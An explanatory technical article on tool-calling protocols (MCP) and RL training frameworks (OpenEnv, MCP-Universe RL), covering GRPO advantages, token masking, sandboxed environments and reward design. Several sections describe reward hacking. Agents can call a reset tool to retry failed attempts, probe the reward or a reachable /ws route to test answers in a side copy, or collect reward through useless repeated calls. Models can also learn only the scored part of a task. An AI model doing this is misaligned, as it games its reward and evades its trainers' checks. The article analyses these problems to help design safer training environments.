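# Tool-use protocols as interfaces between language-model agents and training environments

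## Tool-calling protocols and reinforcement-learning environments

A tool-calling protocol is a set of message formats that lets a language model find and run other programs. By itself, a language model only produces text. To read a web page or change a row in a database, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. A separate program then executes the request. An agent is a model that runs in a loop of writing text, calling tools and reading their results. Its harness is the software that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and determines when the agent stops.

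The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic announced in November 2024, defines messages for listing and calling tools. Without a standard, N applications and M tools may need a separate connector for every pair, or N × M connectors in total. With a standard, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, which reduces the count to N + M, as Roitman (2026) notes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Ten applications and a hundred tools would then need 110 implementations instead of 1,000 connectors.

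Developers also use reinforcement learning to train agents to use tools. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator (a program or another model) scores the attempt. The trainer, the software that runs the process, then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training environment consists of the task, the tools, the state that the tools can change and the scoring. A trainer that uses MCP could in principle reach any tool already available through the protocol, and *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), an open-source training framework, uses MCP as its interface to the environment. But MCP developed around applications such as desktop assistants and code editors, and training requires several things that those applications do not need.

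### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a bank runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools over MCP, and a customer asks an agent to send 50 euros to her landlord. The agent's application connects to the server through an MCP client. It creates one client for each server it uses, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*. The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a text format in which each request carries a number that the reply repeats. If the server runs on the same machine as the client, the messages usually pass through the server's standard input and output; otherwise, they travel over HTTP.

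The client first asks which tools exist, and the server answers:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [{
    "name": "transfer_money",
    "description": "Send money from the customer's account to another account.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "to_account": {"type": "string"},
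        "amount_cents": {"type": "integer"}
      },
      "required": ["to_account", "amount_cents"]
    }
  }]
}}
```

Real messages are longer. Every request also carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and the list includes hints on how long the client may reuse it. The `inputSchema` is written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the permitted structure of data. Here it requires an account and a whole number of cents. A tool may also have an `outputSchema`, which describes the structure of its results.

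The next part of the exchange lies outside the protocol. The harness puts the tool's name, description and schema into the model's context, next to the customer's request, and the model writes a call in whatever notation its developers trained it to use. MCP leaves all of this to the application. The harness recognises the call in the model's output, works out which server offers the tool, and the client sends the second kind of message:

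```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "transfer_money",
            "arguments": {"to_account": "B-42", "amount_cents": 5000}}}

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Sent 50.00 EUR to B-42."}],
  "isError": false
}}
```

The server checks the arguments, moves the money and returns the result. The harness adds the result's text to the model's context, and the model then writes more text, which may be another call or an answer to the customer.

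*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, distinguishes between protocol errors and execution errors. Protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, arrive as JSON-RPC errors with a numeric code. Execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format, arrive as ordinary results with `isError` set to true and a text that explains the problem. Clients should pass that text to the model so that it can try again with better arguments.

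The `isError` field indicates only whether the tool ran without error. If an agent sends 50 euros to the wrong account, the bank's server still completes a valid transfer and sets the field to `false`, as it would for the right account. The protocol has no field for whether the agent did what the customer wanted, which is what the reward in reinforcement learning depends on.

### Reset, step and reward

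Reinforcement learning already had a common interface of its own. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, presented a collection of environments (Atari games, simulated robots, board games) that all answered to the same few commands. Their pattern, written as a loop, looks like this:

```python
observation = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = agent.act(observation)
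    observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

In Gym, `reset` puts the environment into a starting state drawn at random from a distribution and returns what the agent can observe of it. `step` carries out one action and returns four things: the new observation, a numerical reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and extra information for debugging. An episode runs from `reset` until that flag marks its end, and training aims to raise the expected total reward per episode. Brockman and colleagues specified the environment but deliberately left the agent open so that researchers could use any learning method. They also put a version number in each environment's name and promised to raise it with every change, because scores from before and after a change would not be comparable. *Gymnasium* (2024), Gym's successor, keeps both commands and lets the simulation advance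 only through `step`.

A language-model agent roughly fits the pattern. Its action is a passage of text, often containing a tool call, and its observation is the tool's result. The reward often comes only once, after the last step, when the evaluator checks the outcome. For the bank task, a program could compare the accounts before and after and return 1 if the landlord's account had gained exactly 50 euros and no other payment had left the customer's account, and 0 otherwise.

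### How the trainer turns rewards into updates

A reward of 1 does not tell the trainer much until it knows how well the model usually does on the same task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gets that comparison by having the model attempt each task several times. If attempt *i* earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

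$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of attempts in the group. The trainer makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight attempts at the bank transfer succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two successes lie 0.75 above the mean and the six failures 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight for the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The advantages sum to zero, and the rarer outcome always gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude: a single success among eight would get +2.65,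 and a single failure −2.65. When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so a task is useful for GRPO only while the model solves it on some attempts and fails on others.

The calculation assumes that the eight attempts differ only in what the model did. If they shared one bank account, an early attempt could empty it, and later ones would fail even if the model's output was correct. A broken tool can also make the reward wrong. If the server times out during one of the two good attempts and the evaluator records a 0, that attempt gets an advantage of −0.38 instead of +1.73, and the trainer pushes the model away from correct behaviour.

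The same arithmetic explains why trainers run hundreds of episodes at once. A batch of 32 tasks with eight attempts each makes 256 episodes, and the trainer needs a fresh batch for each round of updates because the attempts should come from the current version of the model or one close to it. If the episodes ran one after another, expensive processors would sit idle whenever an agent waited for a web page or a test suite. Running them together lets the hardware compute the next piece of text for many agents in one operation. The idea is older than language-model agents. *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021) describes a library that splits Gym's `step` into a command that starts the work and another that waits for it, so that copies of an environment can run on separate threads. Gymnasium can also run a batch of identical environments independently. Copying a grid of pixels takes few computing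 resources, but copying the bank 256 times means keeping 256 separate sets of accounts.

After an episode the trainer holds a trajectory, the recorded sequence of model outputs and tool results. It updates the weights only on the tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) that the model itself produced. Without the safeguards that implementations add to limit the size of each update, the direction of change is proportional to

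$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t m_{i,t}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to token *t* of attempt *i* given everything before it, and the mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for the prompt, the tool descriptions and the tool results. The model did not write "Sent 50.00 EUR to B-42", so training should not make it more or less likely to produce those words. Training on them would teach the model to imitate the bank's replies, and it might then write an imagined confirmation instead of waiting for a real one. The masked tokens still affect what the model writes next because they remain in its context. The trainer needs an exact record of each token's source to apply the mask, but MCP's messages, which carry text and data between client and server, do not include one.

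### What MCP supplies to a trainer and what it lacks

Set side by side, the two interfaces overlap in the middle of an episode and nowhere else.

| What a trainer needs | Gym pattern | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The available actions | Action space | `tools/list` |
| The form of a valid action | Action space | `inputSchema` |
| A way to act and see the result | `step`, observation | `tools/call`, result |
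| A fresh starting state | `reset` | None |
| A score | Reward from `step` | None |
| The end of the episode | Flag from `step` | None |
| A task | Fixed by the choice of environment | None |

In the first three rows, MCP is richer than Gym. An action in a simple Gym game may be the number 0 or 1, which has no meaning outside that game. An MCP tool comes with a name and an English description that a model can understand without having seen it before.

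Some parts of the protocol resemble the missing environment functions but don't perform them. The value `complete` in a result marks the end of one call, but the agent may have more calls to make. A server can offer prompts, which are reusable text templates, but the protocol doesn't tie a prompt to a starting state or a way of scoring the outcome. A Gymnasium simulation stands still between steps, whereas a live bank or website behind an MCP server keeps changing while the model composes its next call, so two attempts with the same text can meet different conditions. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. This safeguard makes sense for one customer using one assistant, but a training run with hundreds of simultaneous agents could not apply it to each call.

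### The proposal for a universal gym

Roitman proposes to close the gap with MCP's existing features, and asks whether the protocol could become the Gym of tool-using language models. The tools on all connected servers form the agent's action space, and MCP's resources, which are files and records that a server makes available for reading, serve as observations. A tool named `reset_environment` restores the starting state. An ordinary tool result includes the reward. For example, a tool that runs a program's tests might return eight passed, two failed and a reward of 0.8. Roitman applies the scheme to SWE-bench, a benchmark of software faults taken from GitHub, with tools for reading and writing files, searching the code, applying patches and running tests. The reward is the fraction of tests that pass. Any trainer that supports MCP could then use the benchmark without special code. He also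 expects that a model trained to choose from whatever list of tools it finds would cope with lists it has never seen, but he bases this on the interface's design, not on an experiment.

Roitman notes that no standard yet specifies where the reward should appear in a result, what a reset must restore, or how a server should describe its observations. He assumed that an MCP session would correspond to an episode, but Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions from the protocol in July.

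Making everything a tool also exposes the trainer's controls to the agent. If `reset_environment` is on the tool list, the agent can call it halfway through a failing attempt, and if the test tool returns the reward, the agent can check its score repeatedly and adjust its work to the tests instead of the fault. The specification allows a server to show different tools to callers with different credentials, so a trainer could hold a credential that the agent lacks. However, each environment's author would have to set this up, and two authors could do it in incompatible ways. OpenEnv, an interface made for agent environments, gives the trainer its own controls. Combining tools from several servers into one action space can also cause name clashes, because MCP calls for unique tool names only within one server. If two servers both offer a tool called `search`, the client has to rename one before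 the model can tell them apart.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrchestra*, object to MCP on more general grounds. They describe its tools as "stateless callable functions with weak or implicit inter-tool relations" and say the protocol does not represent the environment in which the tools act. Because each application has to supply the environment in its own way, they argue, developers write special code whenever they move an agent to another environment or try to keep parallel runs apart. In their example, an editor, a compiler and a debugger can each be a separate tool, but they work together only if all three use the same version of the code. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a protocol in which an environment is a managed object with an identifier, a version and explicit boundaries, and its tools have stated preconditions and effects.

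The experiments do not settle whether such a protocol would help with training. The main result, 89.04% on the test set of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, is for a whole system with a planning agent and several specialised sub-agents. That system improves itself by revising prompts and code, without changing the models' weights. An MCP server can keep state, as a bank's server obviously does, so MCP is "stateless" only in that it has no way to describe that state. If the bank adds a tool called `get_balance`, the two tools' schemas do not record that calling `transfer_money` changes what `get_balance` will return, although an English description might mention it. An agent can discover this by making a transfer and then checking the balance, but the trainer needs a description of the shared accounts before the first call, because it must make 256 copies of them, restore each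 copy after use and compare the final balances with those the task required.

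## OpenEnv: one interface for the trainer and another for the agent

OpenEnv is an open-source framework for building training environments and running them as servers. It supplements MCP with the controls a trainer needs. The trainer runs episodes through Gym-style commands, while the agent uses MCP tools. Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, launched OpenEnv in October 2025 (Hugging Face, *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*, 2025). In June 2026, a committee that included both founders, Nvidia and Prime Intellect took over its coordination. At the same time, Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) narrowed the project's purpose to standardising how developers publish environments and connect trainers to them, leaving the definition of rewards to other libraries. The Agentic AI Foundation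 (2026), which also hosts MCP, announced in October that Hugging Face had contributed the project to it.

### Two interfaces to one environment

An OpenEnv environment is a Python class with Gym's `reset()` and `step()` methods and a third, `state()`, which returns information such as the episode's identifier and step count. OpenEnv's server offers these methods at `/ws` over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for many messages. The same server can offer tools at `/mcp` using MCP's usual JSON-RPC messages. Hugging Face's *MCP Tools in OpenEnv Environments* assigns `/ws` to the trainer and `/mcp` to agents.

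Darktex (2025), a contributor to the project, had proposed this division in November 2025. An environment would consist of MCP servers and a simulation layer around them. The layer would supply `reset` and `step` during training and be removed in production, so the agent would have the same kind of tools in both settings. A registry would match each production tool with a simulated equivalent. For instance, a bank's registry could replace the real payment tool with one that moves money between test accounts.

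If the tools are ordinary Python functions inside the training program, Hugging Face recommends giving them to the trainer directly rather than through MCP. MCP becomes useful when the environment runs in a container or on another machine, or when other applications need the same tools.

### One call by two routes

The server has two modes. In Hugging Face's *Simulation vs Production Mode*, simulation mode is for training and evaluation, and production mode is for offering the tools as a live service. If the bank from the earlier example ran on OpenEnv, a transfer in simulation mode would look like this:

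```python
env.reset()
obs = env.step(ListToolsAction())
obs = env.step(CallToolAction(
    tool_name="transfer_money",
    arguments={"to_account": "B-42", "amount_cents": 5000},
))
```

The agent reaches the server only through the training program. It writes a call as text, and the training program puts the tool's name and arguments into a `CallToolAction` and passes that to `step()`. The environment forwards the call to its internal MCP server, runs the tool and returns an observation with the result, a reward and a flag for the end of the episode. Since every call goes through `step()`, the trainer can count and record each one and end the episode after it. If the call fails, the observation also contains an error type, which distinguishes an unknown tool or invalid arguments from a timeout or a broken connection.

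In production mode, an MCP client sends `tools/call` straight to `/mcp` and receives the tool's result. The call still moves the money, but it skips the reward, the step count and the check for the end of the episode, none of which a customer's assistant needs. During training, however, a direct call could change the accounts without appearing in the trajectory.

### Keeping `reset` away from the agent

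An agent that could reset its environment could retry a task that the trainer meant it to attempt only once. Suppose it succeeds on 25% of attempts and can tell when it has failed. With three resets, its success rate rises to 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, although it is no better at the task. The trainer would then reinforce resetting, which would be useless at a real bank, where no command brings back money sent to the wrong account. A reset could also hide damage, because an evaluator that compares balances at the end would find the accounts restored.

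OpenEnv's first safeguard is to keep the trainer's commands off the agent's tool list. It reserves the names `reset`, `step`, `state` and `close`, and registering a tool under any of them raises an error. The check covers only names, so an environment's author could still give the agent a tool that resets the environment under another name, such as Roitman's `reset_environment`.

Authors have to take similar care with TRL, Hugging Face's training library. They write a wrapper class around the environment, and TRL turns the class's public methods into tools for the model. The example in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* has a `reset` method for the trainer and an `echo` method for the model. A helper method left public by mistake could also become a tool.

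The second safeguard concerns the routes, meaning the addresses at which the server accepts requests:

| Route | Function | Simulation mode | Production mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/mcp` | List and call tools | Available | Available |
| `/ws` | Reset, step and state over a WebSocket | Available | Available |
| `/reset`, `/step`, `/state` | The same commands over HTTP | Available | Absent |

Simulation mode, the default, puts the control routes on the same server as `/mcp`. An agent that can only call the listed tools can't use those routes. But an agent with a shell or a browser could send a request to `/reset` if its sandbox let it reach the server.

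Production mode removes the HTTP commands but keeps `/ws`, which still accepts a reset message. Hugging Face therefore tells operators to restrict `/ws` through network rules, authentication or a gateway. However, its developer reference, *Core API*, lists `/ws` among the "safe endpoints" that remain in production. An operator who read only that reference might leave `/ws` open.

How much an agent could do through an open `/ws` depends on how the environment separates its sessions. Environments that support several sessions can create a copy for each connection, so a reset message from the agent would normally affect its own copy and not the one the trainer is scoring. The agent could still cheat by trying answers in its own copy, reading the rewards and repeating only a successful answer in the real episode. If both copies used the same outside database, a reset in one could also change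 the other. Once an agent can run code or make network requests, the separation depends on what its sandbox can reach.

### One call per turn or a block of code

The project discusses major design changes in numbered proposals called RFCs ("requests for comments"). RFC 003, which covers MCP, allows two ways of using tools. In ordinary tool calling, the model makes one JSON call per turn. In CodeAct, it writes a block of Python in which the tools are available as functions. Darktex (2026) submitted code for CodeAct in January 2026. When a tool runs on the same machine, ordinary tool calling converts Python data to JSON-RPC and back. CodeAct avoids this conversion because the model's code calls the function directly.

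For training, the number of turns matters more. Suppose an agent has to find out which of eleven calendars have a rule that lets Alice make changes. It could write:

```python
writable = []
for calendar in calendars_list()["items"]:
    rules = acl_list(calendarId=calendar["id"])["items"]
    if any(r["user"] == "alice" and r["role"] == "writer" for r in rules):
        writable.append(calendar["id"])
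print(writable)
```

With one call per turn, the same search takes twelve turns, one to list the calendars and eleven to read their rules, and every result goes into the model's context. The code needs one turn and adds only the final list to the context. But a trainer that treats the block as a single action gets one observation instead of twelve, so it cannot reward or stop the agent between calls. The model also has to plan for surprises in advance, because it does not read each result before its code makes the next call. An agent that writes Python can also try to open network connections, including one to `/ws`, so CodeAct needs a stricter sandbox than a fixed list of tools does.

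### The status of RFC 003

RFC 003 proposes MCP as the standard interface for every action an agent takes. The project published it for comment at the launch in October 2025, and Hugging Face still listed it as "In Review" in June 2026. By then the software already contained much of what the RFC describes, including MCP environments, the two modes and support for code, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*.

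In June, few OpenEnv environments used MCP. Echo, a test environment that repeats messages, and FinQA, which poses questions about companies' financial filings, were built on OpenEnv's standard MCP class, and a calendar environment had its own version of that class. Most others, including Wordle, chess and a web browser, defined their own action types. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), a post by the maintainers dated October 22, again names FinQA and Echo as MCP examples in version 0.9.0 and Wordle as an exception, and advises developers to check which interface an environment supports. OpenEnv's environments share `reset`, `step` and `state`, but each author chooses whether to use MCP.

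### Calendar Gym

The calendar environment, Calendar Gym, comes from Turing, a company that sells training environments. It offers more than 25 MCP tools modelled on Google Calendar, for listing calendars, changing events and granting permissions. Each session has its own database. A scenario file sets the agent's task, the starting data and the database queries that check the outcome, according to Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment*. One query counts the entries that give Alice the right to edit Bob's project calendar, and the check passes only if there is exactly one.

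Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) reports results for a task of this kind. Agents succeeded 89% of the time when they received the calendar's exact identifier, but 41% of the time when the task described the calendar in ordinary language. Some took the first calendar that seemed to match, and some invented an identifier. Turing does not name the models or give the number of attempts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The results also come from testing existing agents, not from training them.

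Turing also sorted 500 failed tool calls by cause. In 51%, the agent chose the right tool but gave it wrong arguments. In 23%, it chose the wrong tool, and in 18%, it made otherwise correct calls in the wrong order. The rest included timeouts and login problems. An MCP schema can catch some bad arguments before the tool runs, such as a missing identifier or the role "admin" where the calendar uses "owner". It cannot catch the mistake behind the 41%, because the identifiers of Bob's personal and project calendars are both valid.

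Turing's example reward has a similar weakness. It adds 1 for a tool call that runs successfully and 0.2 if the agent has taken fewer than five steps, and it subtracts 0.1 for creating a new permission. An agent that grants Alice access with one correct call gets 1.1. An agent that lists the calendars four times and changes nothing gets 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 if the trainer sums the rewards over an episode, as the sample loop in OpenEnv's documentation does. The database query would give the second agent no credit, but it would not detect that an agent had given Alice access to all of Bob's calendars unless further queries checked the other calendars.

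### A reward that taught only the bicycle

Hugging Face's *Pelican SVG Environment* tested what happens when a model is trained on a score that covers only part of a task. The model has to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a text format that describes pictures as shapes with coordinates, and it never sees the result. A program first rejects invalid files and tricks, such as writing the answer on the picture as text. It then runs seven geometric checks, such as whether there are two wheels of similar size with a possible rider above them. A separate vision model can also judge the picture. It first describes the drawing without knowing the task, then answers yes-or-no questions about features such as the beak. When the judge is used, geometry counts for 35% of the score and the judge for 65%.

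Hugging Face trained small models with GRPO in four runs of 80 steps, three with the judge off and one with it on. The developers then scored 24 new drawings from each trained model with the judge on. The results for the model with 1.7 billion parameters were:

| | Untrained | Judge off, two runs | Judge on, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry score | 0.374 | 0.619 and 0.643 | 0.321 |
| Judge's score | 0.005 | 0.008 and 0.014 | 0.002 |
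| Rejected drawings out of 24 | 3 to 13 | 1 and 2 | 11 |

With the judge off, the reward rose throughout training, but the model did not learn to draw a bird. It learned only to write valid files and draw something with the geometry of a bicycle, because two equal circles, a bar between them and any shape on top already earned the full geometry score.

Adding the judge did not help, because only two of the untrained model's 24 drawings got a judge's score above zero, and a score that is zero for a whole group gives GRPO no training signal. Hugging Face also attributes the run's failure to the lower weight on geometry. That explanation is incomplete under the standard GRPO formula. If the judge's score is zero for a whole group, multiplying every geometry score by 0.35 also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.35, so the advantages stay the same. Rare scores above zero, a different trainer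 setting or chance may have contributed, but a single run is not enough to tell which.

### Timeouts scored as bad work

A sound scoring rule can still produce wrong rewards when the software that applies it fails. Sergio Paniego, an OpenEnv maintainer, describes such failures in Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026). He trained a model to write JavaScript programs that paint flowers. A browser turned each program into a picture, and two other models scored it. If the browser took too long or a scoring model did not respond, the attempt got 0, the same as a worthless painting. This happened to about 1.5% of attempts across all runs and 5.2% in the worst run. If the failures were independent, about 11% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one false zero at the average rate, and 35% at the worst run's rate.

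One false zero changes the advantage of every attempt in the group. Suppose seven paintings score 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. By the standard GRPO formula, the best has an advantage of +1.67 and the worst −1.67. If an eighth attempt times out and counts as 0, the best falls to +0.79 and the worst rises to −0.05, because the zero lowers the mean and quadruples the standard deviation. The trainer then distinguishes much less between the seven paintings and pushes hardest against a program that may have been good. Paniego had seen rejected paintings shrink the other advantages this way and turned off the division by the standard deviation. This preserves the score differences between the seven paintings, but the failed attempt still counts as the worst.

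He therefore changed the environment to return no reward after such a failure and excluded the attempt from its group. The post credits the first successful run to four changes in the trainer's settings, including a higher learning rate, so it does not show how much excluding these attempts improved learning.

Dropping failed episodes also creates a problem when the model may have caused the failure. A picture took between 69 and 96 seconds to render, and the limit was 90, so a timeout could come from a slow server or from a program that required too much computation. If the trainer drops every timeout, the model never learns to avoid programs that are too slow. OpenEnv's error types don't distinguish the two cases, since both would count as a timeout. The Pelican environment is more cautious when its judge fails. It leaves the judge's part of the score at zero and marks the drawing as unjudged,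 so the trainer can drop it or try again. Scoring the drawing on geometry alone would have given the model a higher reward whenever it broke the judge.

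## MCP-Universe RL: one training loop for code, web and application tasks

OpenEnv defines how a trainer controls one environment. A training run also needs software that starts hundreds of environments, isolates them from one another and shares the processors among the agents. Salesforce released an open-source framework that does this in August 2026. According to *MCP-Universe RL*, developers rebuild such software for every new kind of task, although a trainer can start and recycle environments for code repositories and web search in much the same way.

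The framework has one layer that manages environments, another that runs and scores episodes, and a third that passes the results to an existing trainer, either veRL or slime. Agents reach every environment through MCP. Salesforce tested the framework by training one model separately on three kinds of task: fixing bugs, answering questions using the web, and operating applications such as shops and banks.

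### One environment for each attempt

Salesforce trained with GRPO and had the model attempt each task eight times. If all eight agents edited the same copy of the code, one could overwrite another's correct repair. Testing only the final code would give all eight the same reward, which would teach the model nothing. Testing the code whenever an agent finished could give that agent credit for another's work.

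The framework therefore gives every attempt its own environment. With 16 tasks in a batch, each round of updates needs 128 environments. A bug-fixing episode has five steps:

1. The framework acquires an environment by building a container from the task's image, which includes the repository with the bug still in it.
2. A setup function checks out the repository.
3. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands for up to 100 turns. The framework records the tokens and marks those that the model wrote, so that the trainer can mask the rest.
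4. The evaluator runs a hidden test suite in the same container. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
5. The framework destroys the container.

The agent reaches the environment only through a gateway, a program that offers the environment's tools over MCP at one address. Each environment has its own gateway and address, so eight agents can call tools with the same name and still reach eight separate containers. The harness can work the same way whether a browser, a repository or a database is behind the address.

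On the trainer's side, the provisioner has four operations. `create` starts an environment, `health_check` tests whether it is working, `reset` restores it for another episode, and `destroy` removes it. As in OpenEnv, these operations are not on the agent's tool list, but an agent with a shell might reach them if its container's network allowed it. *MCP-Universe RL* does not describe the containers' network rules.

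The framework resets or destroys an environment depending on how much the tasks have in common. All the web-research tasks use the same two MCP servers, so the framework starts a pool of identical environments in advance and reuses them. Each bug-fixing task needs its own repository image, so the framework builds these containers on demand, as it does for the application tasks. Salesforce runs the pool on Docker and the on-demand environments on Apptainer, which starts containers without a central background service. The rest of the framework calls only the provisioner's four operations, so a developer can add another container system without changing that code.

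A container isolates only what is inside it, so eight containers can still change the same outside account if their MCP servers connect to it. *MCP-Universe*, the PyPI documentation for an earlier Salesforce package that tests agents over MCP, warns that agents perform real operations on GitHub and strongly recommends a dedicated test account. Eight simultaneous attempts would need eight such accounts, because cleaning up afterwards can't prevent collisions during the episodes. Salesforce's claim that any existing MCP server can plug into training without special code is therefore too broad for servers that change outside accounts. The three training runs avoided this problem because their repositories and databases were inside containers and their web tools only read pages.

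### A task specification field by field

The user describes each task in a JSON file. A web-research task could look like this:

```json
{
  "instance_id": "example_0001",
  "mcp_servers": [{"name": "serper-search"}, {"name": "jina-scrape"}],
  "instruction": "Which river flows through the birthplace of the author of Middlemarch?",
  "evaluators": [{
    "func": "raw",
    "op": "deepresearch.llm_as_judge",
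    "op_args": {"correct_answer": "River Anker"}
  }]
}
```

`instance_id` identifies the task, and `instruction` is the text that the agent receives.

`mcp_servers` names the servers whose tools the agent may use, here one for searching Google and one for reading web pages. Starting a server means running its program, so a specification from a third party needs checking first. The choice of servers also affects how hard the task is. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving an agent tools it does not need in *MCP-Universe*, the benchmark from which Salesforce took the file format. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on map and navigation tasks fell from 22% to 11% with seven servers and 94 tools connected.

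`evaluators` lists the checks that produce the reward. According to PyPI, `func` specifies how to extract a value from the agent's answer, `op` names the comparison, and `op_args` holds any extra information the comparison needs. In the example, `raw` passes on the answer unchanged, and another language model judges whether it matches "River Anker". An exact comparison would reject "the Anker, in Nuneaton", even though that answer is also correct.

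Simpler checks need no judge. The package's sample task asks for the weather in San Francisco. Its evaluator decodes the answer as JSON, extracts the field `city` and compares it with "San Francisco". It doesn't check the weather, so a trainer that used this file unchanged would reward a model that named the right city and made up the forecast.

Tasks with changeable state need more fields. `dockerfile_path` and `build_args` specify how to build the container. `prepares` lists functions that set up the starting state, and `cleanups` lists functions that undo changes. The file contains only the functions' names, and their code is in a registry. Adding a new kind of task can therefore require new code, for example to set up a repository or query a database, but the developer doesn't have to change the training loop.

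### More agents without more environments

If an agent generates text for two seconds and then waits six seconds for a test suite, the GPU running the model is busy only a quarter of the time when it serves no other agents. Running many agents at once uses this idle time, but each agent needs its own live environment. If each environment is a container that takes up 4 GB of memory, 120 agents need 480 GB.

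The framework divides each episode into three stages: acquiring the environment, running the agent and evaluating the result. Each stage has its own limit on how many episodes it handles at once, called its number of workers. Salesforce adopted the stages from *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used three queues of different sizes so that some containers could start or run tests while the GPUs generated text for other agents. This was 1.55 times as fast as running a fixed number of episodes from start to finish, and it kept GPU use at about 90%.

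Salesforce used the bug-fixing task to measure the effect of separate limits, running it on three Nvidia H200 GPUs. It allowed 24 workers to acquire environments and up to 120 environments to be alive at once. With only 24 workers in the run stage, the system generated 147 tokens per second, and most of the live environments could be using memory while they waited for a worker. Salesforce then raised the number of run workers in steps to 120 without raising the limit on environments. Throughput rose to 410 tokens per second, 2.8 times the starting rate, and then levelled off because the GPUs had no more capacity.

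The gain depends on the baseline, in which agents were running in at most one in five of the permitted environments. A system that already ran 60 agents would gain less. The 2.8-fold gain therefore doesn't show that Salesforce's scheduler is better than that of Cao and colleagues, who started from a different baseline and used 16 GPUs of another type.

A second experiment compared two ways of using the GPUs. In the colocated arrangement, the same GPUs alternate between generating episodes and updating the model. In the asynchronous arrangement, some GPUs generate new episodes while others update the model with the previous ones. The asynchronous arrangement reduced the average time for a training step from 1,164 to 572 seconds. At those rates, 60 steps would take about 9.5 hours instead of 19.4. However, Salesforce timed only the first five steps, and episodes may become longer as training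 continues.

Asynchronous training also changes the data slightly. While one set of GPUs updates the model, the other still generates episodes with the old weights, so the trainer may learn from episodes produced by a model one step out of date. *MCP-Universe RL* states that the scheduling settings affect only speed and leave the training signal identical. This is fair for changes to the number of run workers, but it isn't strictly true of asynchronous training. The delay is small, but Salesforce did not compare how well the model learned with synchronous and asynchronous training.

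### Three runs with different tools

Salesforce trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, once in each domain. All three runs used the same learning rate, batch size and number of attempts per task.

| | Bug fixing | Web research | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | R2E-Gym | DeepDive | AgentWorldModel |
| Number of tasks | 4,574 | 2,234 | 3,315 |
| Tools | One shell | Web search and page reading | Each application's own tools |
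| Maximum turns | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Evaluator | Hidden tests | A language model with a reference answer | Database query or other code |
| Success rate, start to end | 0.11 to 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Highest success rate | Near 0.6 | 0.65 | Near 0.7 |
| Mean response length in tokens, start to end | 13,000 to 33,000 | Under 3,000 to about 40,000 | 1,000 to over 5,000 |

The bug-fixing agent had the shortest tool list but the widest access to its environment. With a shell, it could run any command that its container allowed. The web-research agent could search for and read pages but had no tool for changing anything. The application agent could place orders or move money, but only through the functions of each synthetic application, which a language model had written.

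In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) started from real code changes in ten repositories and had a language model write most of the problem descriptions, so *MCP-Universe RL* is not quite right to describe the tasks as real GitHub issues. To check a repair, they looked for tests that failed before the original change and passed after it, and generated such tests where none existed. The artificial descriptions may not matter much for training. In a comparison using 400 recorded solutions of each kind, models trained on real issues solved 28.0% of a separate set of problems, and models trained on artificial ones solved 27.8%.

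Salesforce interprets the longer responses as a sign that the agents learned to investigate more before acting. It does not say whether the lengths include tool results, but judging by its own figures, they probably do. At 13,000 tokens each, 128 bug-fixing attempts contain about 1.7 million tokens. Generating that many at 410 tokens per second would take more than an hour, but a training step took less than ten minutes. Unless the speed tests used much smaller batches, part of the length must be text that the agents read. The model may still have investigated more, but some of the growth could come from opening longer files or web pages.

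Some of the extra searching may also have been repetitive. Salesforce gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for repeated searches. *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), the source of the web-research questions, subtracted a small penalty from the reward when an agent's searches resembled one another. This reduced the number of tool calls during training.

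### What the success rates measure

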